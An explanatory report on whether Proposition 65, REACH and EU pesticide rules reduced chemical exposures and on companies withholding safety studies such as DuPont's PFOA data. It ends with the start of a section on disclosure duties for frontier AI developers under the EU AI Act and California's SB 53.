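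### Levels in California and the rest of the country

*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) used 1999 to 2016 data from a national health survey that examines about 5,000 people a year in 15 places. The survey measures only a fraction of the more than 850 chemicals on California's list. Of the 37 chemicals studied, California had listed 11 before 1999, 11 during the study period and four afterwards. The other 11 were unlisted but related to listed chemicals.

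Only the 11 chemicals listed during the period allow a comparison of levels before and after listing. The baseline is imperfect for four of these (DEHP, toluene, chloroform and acrylamide), because California had already listed them for a different kind of harm and companies already had to warn about them.

The public survey data don't reveal where people live, so the team obtained access to restricted records that identify Californians. They then compared the change after listing in California with the change elsewhere, adjusting for age, sex, income and ethnicity, and for smoking where it mattered. In simplified form, their model is

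ln(*C*) = *a* + *bL* + *cK* + *d*(*L* × *K*)

Here *C* is the concentration in a person's blood or urine, *L* is 1 if California has listed the chemical and 0 if it hasn't, and *K* is 1 for Californians and 0 for everyone else. The change after listing is *b* outside California and *b* + *d* inside it, so *d* is the difference between the two. For bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use in hard plastics and can linings, *b* was about −0.5, so levels outside California fell to e^−0.5, or 61%, of their earlier level. The table gives approximate percentages for all 11 chemicals, calculated from the rounded results.

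| Chemical | Listed | Change outside California | Change in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 2013 | −39% | −33% |
| BBP (a phthalate) | 2005 | −39% | −33% |
| DEHP (a phthalate) | 2003 | −33% | −33% |
| DnBP (a phthalate) | 2005 | −33% | −26% |
| Chloroform | 2009 | −18% | −18% |
| Toluene | 2009 | −18% | −18% |
| DiDP (a phthalate) | 2007 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Acrylamide | 2011 | No clear change | No clear change |
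| Cyanide | 2013 | +22% | +22% |
| DiNP (a phthalate) | 2013 | +35% | +65% |
| Naphthalene | 2002 | +49% | +65% |

Six of the 11 fell in both groups. The average change in California did not differ significantly from the change elsewhere for any of the 11.

The increase in DiNP is misleading because the model compares only the average level before listing with the average after it. The level rose until 2011–12, slipped slightly in 2013–14, and fell by 65% in the next two years. If a chemical's level is 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the surveys before listing and 8 and 4 in the surveys after it, the average rises from 5 to 6, even though the level has halved since its peak. The naphthalene result is also weak, since there was only one year of data before the listing, and people also breathe in naphthalene from mothballs, diesel exhaust and wildfires.

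### Two explanations for a nationwide fall

A company that removes BPA from a bottle to avoid a Californian warning will probably sell the new bottle in every state, so people's BPA levels would fall as much in Ohio as in California. They would also fall equally if the company had dropped BPA because of bad publicity or a federal rule, and California's list had made no difference. A value of *d* near zero fits both explanations. The comparison can isolate only effects confined to California, such as shoppers there reading a warning and choosing another product, and it showed no sign of a large effect of that kind.

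The survey can detect the effect of a state policy when that effect is large and local. Californians had lower levels than other Americans of several chemicals associated with diesel exhaust, and the state, mostly through its air regulator, had cut diesel emissions by 78% between 1990 and 2014. Overall, Californians had lower levels of 18 of the 37 chemicals and higher levels of only four. But lower levels were about as common for chemicals not listed under Proposition 65 as for listed ones, so the law is unlikely to be the main reason.

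Factory emissions offer a better test than consumer products, because a cleaner factory in California doesn't clean the air in Ohio. Polsky and Schwarzman cite an Environmental Defense Fund comparison of releases reported to the TRI during Proposition 65's first decade. Releases of listed chemicals fell considerably more in California than nationally, while releases of unlisted chemicals did not. They call this "proof positive" that the law deterred pollution. That claim is too strong, because the companies reported the figures themselves and California may have regulated the same chemicals more strictly in other ways. Still, the comparison is better evidence than a nationwide decline. National biomonitoring would miss many such improvements, because only people near the factories benefit.

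Unlisted chemicals give a rough idea of what would have happened to consumer products without the law. Of the 15 chemicals that California had not listed by 2016, 11 became less common in people's bodies. PFOS, one of the PFAS chemicals, fell by 77%, and two preservatives called parabens declined after consumer campaigns against them. These 15 chemicals are an imperfect comparison group because the government mostly monitors chemicals that already worry people, which companies have several reasons to abandon. But they show that levels often fall without a listing.

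BPA levels were also falling long before California listed the chemical. *Determining EDC exposure* reports that women's average urinary BPA fell from 2.8 micrograms per gram of creatinine (a waste product that researchers use to correct for diluted urine) in 2003–04 to 1.9 in 2011–12, 1.4 in 2013–14 and 1.2 in 2015–16. The decline became faster around the time of the listing in 2013, but much of this faster decline came before anyone had to print a label. California removed BPA from the list after a court case and put it back only in 2015, and companies have a year after a listing before they must warn. The listing may still have contributed if companies acted in anticipation, as interviewees in a later study said they often do.

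### Why the phthalate declines are hard to attribute

Among the phthalates, DEHP provides the strongest evidence that Proposition 65 had an effect. After the state listed it for reproductive harm in 2003, enforcers brought several well-publicised cases, and companies agreed in settlements to remove it from their products. Knox and colleagues consider it very likely that the law reduced exposure to DEHP. The settlements are better evidence of this than the timing of the decline in exposure, because they committed companies to specific changes.

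But Congress and Washington State also restricted phthalates in children's products in 2008. California separately limited some uses of DEHP, and campaigners pressed shops to stop selling products with any phthalates. Levels of DEP, a phthalate that California has never listed, began to fall in 2007.

The figures for DnBP, which California listed in 2005, fit these later events better than they fit the listing. Women's average level was 22.9 micrograms in 2005–06 and 23.1 in 2007–08, so it had not fallen after more than a year of compulsory warnings. By 2011–12 it had fallen to 9.8. The federal law covered children's products, so it can't fully explain a drop among women, but it came at about the right time.

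Subtracting the effect of these other laws could also understate what Proposition 65 achieved. Polsky and Schwarzman conclude from legislative records that California's listings, and the science behind them, helped bring about the state and federal restrictions on phthalates in toys. Other states also use the list. Maine has used it to identify chemicals of concern in children's products, and it was the only authoritative source for more than 200 of those chemicals.

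### Replacing a listed chemical with a relative

When a company has to stop using a chemical, the cheapest replacement is often a close chemical relative, which may work without a new product design or new machinery. It may also cause the same harm, but Proposition 65 gives companies no reason to test it. One manager at an electronics company told Polsky and Schwarzman's team that you could get rid of a listed chemical and "replace it with plutonium and that would be totally fine". REACH lets companies use data on a safe chemical to argue that a similar one is safe, a method called read-across, but California doesn't require a warning for a chemical just because it resembles a listed one.

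Bisphenol S (BPS), the best-known example, can replace bisphenol A (BPA) in plastic bottles, till receipts and the linings of food cans. Between 2013–14 and 2015–16, the median level of BPA in Americans fell by 15%, while the median level of BPS rose by 20%.

The rise in BPS is less certain than these figures suggest, because the survey had measured it in only two rounds. In Knox and colleagues' adjusted analysis, the margin of error for the average trend included zero, and the increase was clear only among people with fairly high levels. Women's average BPA fell by 0.2 micrograms per gram of creatinine, while their BPS rose by only 0.05. Knox and colleagues cite separate research on pregnant women that found increases in both BPS and another relative, bisphenol F, between 2006 and 2019. Replacement was clearly happening, but these figures don't show that it cancelled out the decline in BPA.

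The evidence is stronger for phthalates, which have more years of data. As DnBP declined, the median level of its unlisted relative DiBP rose by 240% between 2001–02 and 2015–16. DiNP rose as DEHP fell. *Temporal Trends in Phthalate Exposures* (Zota, Calafat and Woodruff, 2014) had already tracked phthalates in 11,071 Americans up to 2010. Other scientists replied that DiNP interferes less with male hormones than the phthalates it was replacing. *Changing Trends in Phthalate Exposures* (Zota and Woodruff, 2014) answered that DiNP could still add to the effects of other phthalates. If DiNP is less potent, the switch may have been an improvement, though a smaller one than the fall in DEHP suggests.

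California can list the replacement as well, but this takes years. It listed DiNP ten years after it listed DEHP for reproductive harm, and DiNP levels then dropped sharply. It has since listed BPS, and in January 2025 it added harm to male reproduction to the grounds for that listing. According to Alston & Bird's *Possible Prop. 65 Listing for Bisphenols Class Poses Compliance Challenge* (2025), the state has considered listing a whole class of bisphenols. Knox and colleagues favour listing by class because it keeps companies from switching to a closely related chemical. But a class may include chemicals that nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless. Some Proposition 65 settlements instead restrict what the company may use as a replacement.

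### What companies told interviewers

Jennifer Ohayon of the Silent Spring Institute, a research group that studies chemicals and health, interviewed company representatives for two studies. Polsky and Schwarzman used 17 of these interviews, which Ohayon conducted in 2018 with manufacturers, retailers, consultants and large purchasers such as a hospital operator. The team approached the five highest-revenue companies in each sector and leading "green" businesses, and interviewed those that agreed.

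Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman later published a study of 32 interviews across more than a dozen sectors. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) gives the main results. Of the interviewees, 78% said Proposition 65 had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 81% used the list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63% said the law also led them to change products sold outside California. This study probably isn't independent of the earlier one, because both used the same interviewer and belong to the same project, and the 32 interviews may include the earlier 17.

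The interviews are most useful for showing how little some companies knew about the chemicals in their products. A clothing brand can design, order and sell a shirt without learning which chemicals the mill used. One consultant described telling clients that a product they thought had ten ingredients had 42, including three on the Proposition 65 list. According to Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows*, 69% of the interviewees in the later study used the law to request ingredient information from suppliers. Several had dropped suppliers that wouldn't change their formulas.

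Large buyers have the most success with such requests. Perfume makers guard their recipes, but a household-products company with several billion dollars in sales told Ohayon that it bought only from those that disclosed every component. It also gave them a list of approved chemicals and had them revise fragrances when it expected California to list an ingredient. Seventh Generation, which sells environmentally friendly cleaning products, looked for a supplier that could guarantee essentially no detectable 1,4-dioxane, a detergent contaminant on California's list.

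In these cases the law forced companies to disclose information, though mostly to each other. The public didn't see the ingredient lists, and suppliers sometimes disclosed them only under confidentiality agreements. Companies were also usually trying to locate known hazards, so their requests did little to reveal new ones.

### How far to trust the interviews

The 32 interviewees weren't a random sample, and companies proud of their chemical policies were probably more willing to talk. The true share reporting reformulation could therefore fall outside the margin of error for a random sample, which would be about 61% to 89%. Suppose 40 of 100 companies have reformulated a product because of the law. If half of those 40 agree to an interview but only a tenth of the other 60 do, the researcher speaks to 26 companies, and 77% of them have reformulated.

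The 78% also doesn't show how much changed. A company that removed one solvent from one product counts as much as one that reformulated its whole range. Interviewees had to remember why their company had made a change, perhaps years earlier, and European rules and customers' complaints may also have contributed. People who work on chemical regulations may overestimate how much those regulations matter to their colleagues.

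The pharmacy chain CVS has a written policy that prohibits Proposition 65 warnings on its products when a safe and effective alternative would serve customers equally well, so some of the evidence doesn't depend on memory. Interviewees also criticised the law freely and complained about too many warnings, so they weren't simply praising it. The interviews are good evidence that some large companies reformulated because of Proposition 65, but they can't show how common this was among all the businesses the law covers.

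The researchers also have ties to the law. Polsky formerly enforced it as a deputy attorney general, and Knox and colleagues were partly funded by payments that Proposition 65 litigants directed to their institute in place of penalties. Their paper is nevertheless more cautious about causes than the state's account of it. Knox and colleagues wrote that the law "appears to have prompted" manufacturers to drop certain chemicals. OEHHA's *Informing Californians’ Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures* starts its quotation at "prompted" and says the research confirms the law's positive impact.

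### Avoiding the label and the lawsuit

The tests and interviews suggest that Proposition 65 worked more because companies tried to avoid printing warning labels than because shoppers read them. If shoppers' choices had been the main cause, levels should have fallen more in California, where the labels appeared, than in other states. Interviewees said their companies wanted to avoid the warning even though they thought Californians had grown numb to it. One reason was that the same package might be sold elsewhere. A flooring company worried that customers in other states, who had never seen such a label, might think its product was unusually dangerous.

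The threat of a lawsuit adds to this pressure. One consultant told potential clients that they could pay a lawyer $48,000 after somebody found a listed chemical in their product, or pay the consultant the same amount to look for it first. In the 2025 study, 41% of interviewees had chosen to eliminate listed chemicals rather than reduce them to the state's safe harbour levels. Companies found it hard to work out what concentration those levels allowed in a product.

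This finding and the evidence that many businesses print warnings they don't need mostly concern different businesses, so they conflict less than they seem to. The interviewees came largely from companies with famous brands, staff toxicologists and enough buying power to make suppliers answer questions. A small soap maker has none of these, so a precautionary warning is often its cheapest option. Polsky and Schwarzman point out that only a small fraction of the products in a typical shop carry a warning, even if it seems like more.

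Labels and lawsuits weren't always enough to get a chemical out of products. Enforcers brought many cases over phthalates in vinyl flooring in 2010 and 2011, but campaign groups still found phthalates in 58% of the samples they tested in 2015. The groups then pressured the big retailers, and found none in 2018. Proposition 65 helped the campaigners, who used California's 2013 listing of one phthalate, DiNP, to argue against all phthalates, but retailers could have ignored the listing if nobody had drawn attention to it.

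### Cost, litigation and trivial risks

Critics reply that even if companies did reformulate, the benefit may not have been worth the cost. According to a legal handbook that Polsky and Schwarzman cite, the law has affected an estimated 47,000 businesses, which have spent perhaps $1 billion on compliance. That would be about $21,000 each, but the handbook gives no source for the total. The trade groups CBA and CalChamber (2024) argued in a letter to the state that official cost estimates for changing warnings leave out staff time, consultants, lawyers and the work of informing every online retailer. These costs are real, though the groups have an interest in making them look large.

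Critics object to the litigation partly because they think it is unfair. CalChamber complains in *Proposition 65* (2025) that the burden of proof on businesses has created a "bounty hunter environment". In 2006 a California court called it "absurdly easy" to bring a Proposition 65 case. Some retailers may pay to settle weak claims because a defence would cost more. Polsky and Schwarzman concede that some lawyers seem to sue mainly for money over violations that hardly matter for health. But the mechanism they describe depends on companies expecting to be sued. Tighter limits on private suits would spare some businesses unfair claims, but would also weaken the pressure on others to find out what is in the products they sell.

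Critics also say that the law treats trivial risks like serious ones. The best-known example is coffee, which contains small amounts of a listed chemical formed during roasting. The state exempted coffee in 2019, after widespread ridicule of a proposed cancer warning. Companies may also spend heavily on reformulating a product to remove a trace of a chemical that was harming nobody.

The research doesn't settle whether the law is worth its cost. Knox and colleagues measured exposure but didn't estimate how much illness the declines prevented. Polsky and Schwarzman deliberately set out the law's benefits without weighing them against its faults. The case for the law is strongest for lead, which has no known safe level and has drawn more than 5,800 enforcement notices. Settlements have reduced lead in products such as taps, hair dye and calcium supplements. The case is much weaker for products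 in which the listed chemical was barely above the warning threshold and the company replaced it with an untested substitute.

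## Hazards that the rules missed or that companies withheld

A company that replaces BPA with an untested relative such as bisphenol S may introduce a hazard that nobody has looked for. Even if a company tests a chemical, it may withhold the result, or the authority that receives the result may never examine it, or may examine it and do nothing.

Case histories explain these failures in more detail than any audit, but they can't show how often the failures happen. People write them only after something has gone wrong, not when a manufacturer tests a solvent, reports a mild hazard and changes the label.

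### Never tested

REACH's standard tests don't directly measure how a chemical affects the developing brain. That takes a developmental neurotoxicity study, in which laboratory staff dose female rats every day through pregnancy and nursing, then examine the pups' brains and test how they move, startle, learn and remember. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) cites an estimate that laboratories had tested only about 165 chemicals this way by 2020. Companies had registered nearly 22,000 substances under REACH by May 2018, according to EEB. Even if all 165 were among them, fewer than 1% would have such a study, and many of the 165 are pesticides. The study is expensive. It also covers only a few brain functions, and people are sometimes much more sensitive than rats, so even a study that finds no harm leaves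 some doubt.

The REACH requirements that Rudén and Hansson listed also include no test designed to detect hormone disruption, though the long reproductive studies can reveal some of its effects. Pesticide companies have to submit much more data. In 2018 the EU refused to renew approval of the insecticide pymetrozine, partly because it damaged hormone-producing organs in several species. An industrial chemical sold at 50 tonnes a year doesn't normally need the long reproductive studies, so its dossier is less likely to reveal such damage.

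REACH also leaves gaps for substances made or imported in low volumes. It has criteria for substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, but Rudén and Hansson found that the required data were sufficient to apply them only from 100 tonnes. Each company counts only its own volume towards the one-tonne threshold, so 50 companies could each import 0.9 tonnes of the same substance every year, bringing a total of 45 tonnes into the EU without a dossier.

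In 2013 the European Commission considered asking for more data on low-volume substances and requiring companies to register some polymers. It concluded that it knew too little about the effects on innovation and competitiveness to change the low-volume rules, and too little about whether registering polymers was necessary or feasible. Polymers are exempt from registration, so companies file no dossiers on them, which helps keep regulators ignorant of their hazards.

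The rules miss the combined effects of mixtures at any volume, because each dossier covers one substance. Suppose a woman absorbs ten chemicals that all interfere with the same hormone, each at 30% of its safe level. Ten separate assessments would show no problem, but if the effects add up, her total exposure is three times the safe level. Zota and Woodruff had such combined effects in mind when they warned about the phthalate DiNP.

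Gaps in testing rarely cause a scandal, because there is no hidden study for a journalist or lawyer to find. The best-documented cases therefore involve companies that did test their chemicals.

### DuPont and PFOA

The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals law, requires companies to tell EPA immediately if they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. DuPont had used PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, in connection with Teflon since 1951 at its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. By 1987 it also knew that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own community guideline of one part per billion. According to EPA's memorandum on the case, DuPont reported neither finding.

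In 1997, EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous waste permit. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 placenta data. EPA received the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained them while suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water. In 2004, Bilott also sent EPA blood tests of 12 people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with about 5 for Americans in general.

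EPA filed two complaints against DuPont in 2004. During negotiations, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents. EPA had already seen most of the material, but it found three rat studies from 1997 that DuPont should have reported. In December 2005 the company agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. A spokesperson quoted in *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA.

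The fine was large by EPA's standards but small compared with what the law allowed. For the placenta data alone, the maximum was $25,000 a day, later $27,500, for almost 20 years. EPA's lawyers worked out how much of this they could lose in court:

| Outcome in court | Maximum fine for withholding the placenta data |
|---|---|
| EPA wins on every point | $183.8m |
| The judge counts only the last five years before the complaint | $16.6m |
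| The judge finds that the silence didn't directly disrupt EPA's work | $6.1m |
| DuPont wins on both points | About $0.6m |

The last figure combines EPA's two reductions. DuPont was ready to argue that the human results only confirmed similar animal data it had already submitted. No judge had imposed the maximum daily penalty for this kind of violation. EPA had also weakened its case on drinking water. From 1991 to 1996 it ran a programme that let companies report old findings and settle past violations on favourable terms. The agency's letters and amendments were so unclear that the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of what DuPont still had to report.

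Delay made the fine even cheaper. At an interest rate of 5%, paying a $10.25 million fine 24 years later is equivalent to paying about $3.2 million at the start, even for a company that is certain it will be caught. But DuPont also faced the residents' lawsuit, without which EPA might never have seen the data.

In May 2006, five months after the settlement, DuPont told EPA that it had failed to submit further rat studies, according to Reliable Plant. The fine may have prompted the company to search its files properly, or DuPont may have found the studies earlier and withheld them.

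### Brain studies missing from EU files

PFOA is a single case, and a lawsuit brought it to light. In *What you don't know can still hurt you* (2022), Axel Mie and Christina Rudén of Stockholm University reported that the EU file on the herbicide glyphosate lacked a 2001 study in which one form of glyphosate affected the behaviour of young rats. They then looked for withheld studies systematically. They searched for developmental neurotoxicity studies of pesticides that companies had given to EPA, and checked whether the same studies appeared in the companies' latest EU dossiers.

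They could make the comparison for 35 studies, and nine of them (26%) were missing from the EU dossiers without any explanation. Here is what they knew about the nine in 2023:

| Pesticide | Year of study | Sponsor | Effect on EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | 2005, repeated 2007 | Syngenta | Lower exposure limits |
| Ethoprophos | 2004 | Bayer | Contributed to loss of approval |
| Pymetrozine | 2003 | Syngenta | Contributed to a stricter hazard classification |
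| Fenamidone | 2005 | Bayer | Possible |
| Fluazinam | 2005 | ISK | Possible |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | 2001 | Syngenta | Possible |
| Pyridaben | 2007 | Nissan Chemical | Possible |
| Fenamiphos | 2004 | Bayer | None |
| Buprofezin | About 2002 | Unknown | Unknown |

Unlike most case histories, this one shows what share of studies companies withheld. But the 26% applies to one unusual type of study, which the EU didn't routinely require, and companies may be more careful with studies that every dossier must contain. The method also can't detect a study that a company withheld from both the US and the EU, so the true share could be higher.

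The count of nine is correct for the latest dossiers, but EU officials already knew of at least one of the studies. Mie and Rudén themselves report that officials evaluated the ethoprophos study in 2005. In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, Bayer says it told officials that the fenamidone study existed. The glyphosate study tested a salt that companies no longer sell and that the EU used to regulate separately.

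Bayer and Syngenta both deny breaking the law. Bayer argues that the studies of ethoprophos and fenamiphos weren't finished when it first applied for approval, and that the law later required it to report only results suggesting that a product no longer met the approval criteria. This argument is partly persuasive for the original applications, but it doesn't explain why the studies were still missing a decade later, when EU rules required a "full and unbiased report" of the studies conducted or a justification for any omission. By then Bayer had sold ethoprophos and fenamiphos to AMVAC, and it says it had passed on all the studies. If so, AMVAC left them out, but Bayer itself filed the last dossier on a third pesticide, fenamidone.

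Syngenta's representative told the European Parliament in July 2023 that the company hadn't submitted the studies because "they were not mandatory" and it had decided that they contained nothing new. This is hard to reconcile with the case of pymetrozine, an insecticide that ECHA's risk assessment committee classified as a suspected reproductive toxicant based on the missing study and two others. The committee said that each effect alone would probably not have led to the classification, but that together they showed that pymetrozine could harm development. A company that decides on its own which studies are relevant can easily leave out part of such a pattern, even in good faith.

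At the same hearing, Claire Bury, a senior European Commission official, said the companies had breached their legal obligations by omitting the studies, according to a Guardian report reprinted by Vietnam Agriculture as *‘Outrageous’: MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023). She also said that none of the studies would have been a "decisive factor" in regulatory decisions. That may be true of whether pesticides kept their approval, but not of exposure limits, since EU authorities based the new limits for abamectin directly on the missing studies.

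Mie and Rudén don't claim to know why the studies were missing, and they didn't test whether the nine had worse results than the 26 that companies included. The fenamiphos case looks more like disorganisation than concealment. In 2016, AMVAC asked to be excused from doing a brain study, although Bayer had done one in 2004. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) obtained Bayer's study and found no effects on the pups' brains or behaviour, so the study would have helped AMVAC's application.

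Fruit growers in northern Italy spray the fungicide fluazinam on apple orchards, and one summer scientists found it in the grass of 12 of 24 nearby playgrounds. In one study, rats exposed to it before birth had smaller brains as adults, though EPA didn't rely on this result when it set its limits. The study wasn't in the 2016 EU dossier, so officials couldn't use it to judge whether the playgrounds were safe. According to *Fraud scandal in EU pesticide approval system has kept neurotoxic pesticide*, by the campaign group PAN Europe, later research at Stockholm University concluded that the study had found major harm to brain development.

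No EU country is known to have fined a company for withholding a pesticide study, and the European Commission has no power to do so. By comparison, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million in 2012 for failing to give US regulators safety data on a diabetes drug.

### Notifying studies before they begin

Since March 2021 the EU has had a rule meant to stop companies from withholding unfavourable studies. A company must notify EFSA before it begins a safety study to support an application for a pesticide, a food additive or another product that EFSA assesses, and the laboratory must notify EFSA of the study too. When the company applies for approval, officials compare its dossier with the database of notifications. If the dossier lacks a notified study and the company can't justify the omission, the application is invalid. The company can resubmit it with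 the missing study, but the assessment then starts only after a further six months, according to EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023). For a product with high sales, that delay may cost the company more than many fines would.

The rule also makes it harder for a company to repeat a study until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a pesticide harms the developing brain, but any one study has a 30% chance of missing the effect. If the company runs three studies, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The company could submit only that study and withhold the others if it did not have to notify EFSA of all three.

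A company could still hide a study if neither it nor the laboratory it hired, perhaps one outside the EU, notified EFSA. But the company would have to decide this before it knew the result, and it would then have trouble using a favorable study because EFSA would ask why nobody had notified it.

Companies use the system. EFSA (2024) counted 26,473 notified studies between March 2021 and November 2024, about two-thirds of them on pesticides. In the same period it received 286 pesticide dossiers, of which 182 had been declared admissible, and finished its work on 41. Readers can't tell from these counts how many notified studies never appeared in a dossier, or whether any of those had bad results. Counting such cases would be the best test of the rule.

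An *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025), published by FEFANA, which represents makers of feed ingredients, complains that notifications and confidentiality checks delay assessments, especially for small companies. Officials who evaluate dossiers in the member states have had difficulty getting details of notifications, which EFSA gives them "strictly on a need-to-know basis". In May 2026 member states put access to the database on the agenda of EFSA's *35th Pesticide Steering Network meeting* (2026).

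The rule doesn't cover industrial chemicals registered under REACH, or any study that began before March 2021. Those older studies will remain most of the evidence on pesticides for years, because few new substances are approved and companies seldom repeat old studies when they renew an approval. When Mie and Rudén wrote, only four of the 318 conventional active substances approved in the EU had received their first approval in the previous five years.

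Mie and Rudén suggest two ways to find older studies. EU authorities could compare their files with EPA's. Rudén called this "low-hanging fruit" in an interview reported in *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (Lawler, 2023). National inspectors could also collect the lists of studies that laboratories already have to keep and compare them with the dossiers. This second check would find studies that companies had not shown to any regulator.

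Notification also leaves the company to decide how to do the study. Earlier tests had suggested that fenamidone affected brain weight in one strain of rat, so EPA asked Bayer for a brain study in that strain. Bayer submitted one in a different strain. Mie and Rudén propose that authorities commission the studies and bill the companies. More than a million Europeans had asked for something similar in a petition against glyphosate. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Transparency for public trust?* (2019) recounts that the EU responded with the law that introduced notification. That law left testing with the companies.

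### Filed but not examined

A study can be in the file without anyone noticing what it found. In January 2005, reviewers working for EPA read Bayer's study of ethoprophos and saw that male pups were unusually active at every dose. An EU evaluation of the same study, dated April 2005, mentioned no effects on the pups' behaviour at any dose, and the EU approved the pesticide in 2007. EFSA adopted the American reading only after AMVAC applied for renewal without the study and outsiders pointed out what EPA had found. (Bayer disputes this history, saying that the study wasn't complete at the time of the EU evaluation.)

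Officials who rely on a laboratory's own conclusions are likely to miss such effects. Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's conclusion with a regulator's for six of the nine studies, which is a very small sample. In four, the regulator found harm at a lower dose than the laboratory had. In one, it found harm at the same dose but identified a more serious effect. In the sixth, the two agreed.

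Mie and colleagues re-examined a study that the manufacturer of the insecticide chlorpyrifos had submitted, and found changes in the size of part of the brain at every dose, which the original summary had not reported. A reply, *Letter to the editor regarding “safety of safety evaluation of pesticides”*, says that authorities in the United States, Canada, Australia and the EU had reviewed and accepted the study. Their acceptance shows that the study wasn't hidden, but it is weaker evidence that the summary was right, since several authorities can overlook the same effect if they all start from the same summary.

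Pesticide officials receive the full study reports, but some REACH dossiers summarise the evidence in only a few sentences, and most have never had a compliance check, according to the Baltic Sea Centre's *European chemicals regulation needs greater transparency* (2019). Even an official who read such a short summary closely could miss the kind of problem that EPA's reviewers saw in the ethoprophos study.

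### Examined but not acted on

By the end of 2018, EU member states had evaluated 94 substances suspected of posing risks under REACH and confirmed concerns about 46. According to the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), which campaigns for stricter rules, authorities had begun to control the risks of only 12. One was restricted, one was on the list of substances of very high concern, and ten were awaiting an official hazard classification. Authorities had started no action on the other 34, or 74%. Some of the evaluations had finished too recently for governments to have responded. But even a formal proposal can take years to become law, so many of the 46 were probably still on sale under the old conditions long after officials had confirmed the problem.

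The history of the insecticide abamectin shows where delays occur. The EU must approve a pesticide before anyone can sell it, and officials examine pesticides much more closely than REACH substances.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Syngenta's first brain study; Sweden authorises a product containing abamectin |
| 2007 | Syngenta repeats the study because some brain measurements were unreliable |
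| 2008 | The EU decides to approve abamectin without seeing either study |
| 2013 | A company applies to change the conditions of approval, again without the studies |
| 2016 | Five other companies apply for renewal and don't mention the studies |
| 2016–2018 | Austria, which is reviewing the application, asks Syngenta for them |
| 2022 | EFSA bases lower exposure limits on delayed sexual development in the rats |
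| March 2023 | The EU renews the approval and limits or ends some uses, such as on apples |
| April 2023 | Sweden withdraws its authorisation of the product |

Mie told the European Parliament that withholding had delayed decisions by 18 years in one case, which matches the time between the first abamectin study and the new restrictions. But officials' first realistic opportunity to act was the approval decision in 2008, so the delay was about 15 years. Eight to ten of those years passed before Austria asked for the studies, and obtaining and reviewing them and reaching a decision took the other five to seven. Earlier disclosure would have saved a great deal of time, but regulators were also slow once they had the data.

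Regulators were also slow to act on PFOA. EPA received DuPont's placenta data in 2001, 20 years after the company obtained them, and issued a drinking-water order for the area around the plant in 2009. According to EPA, it amended the order in 2017 to require treatment or alternative water wherever a supply contained more than 70 parts per trillion. Thirty years earlier, DuPont's own tests had found that local tap water exceeded a guideline about 14 times as high.

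## What frontier AI developers must disclose and how good the disclosures have been

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run most of the safety tests on their own products, as chemical manufacturers do. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives people or ignores instructions. Regulators and the public have to rely on this evaluation evidence, which consists of the test results and the methods behind them.

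Until 2026, neither American nor European law required developers to publish this evidence, and they published it irregularly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a report in August. The EU and California now require a report around the time of release, but neither requires an official to judge the report adequate before the model is released.

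### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act leaves most of the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted its safety chapter, describe the Code as voluntary and the chapter as one way to comply with the Act, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Developers that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply in some other way. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta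 refused to sign.

According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. The report describes the risks the developer identified, how it analysed them and what it did about them, and the public sees at most a summary. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it submits an interim report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the same process applies before a significant update and goes "far beyond current industry practices".

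A signatory can release its model once it has filed the report, without the AI Office's approval. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict it or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement for models already on the market starts in August 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

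### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law specifically on the safety of frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, every developer of such a model, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. The basic report covers details such as the release date and intended uses.

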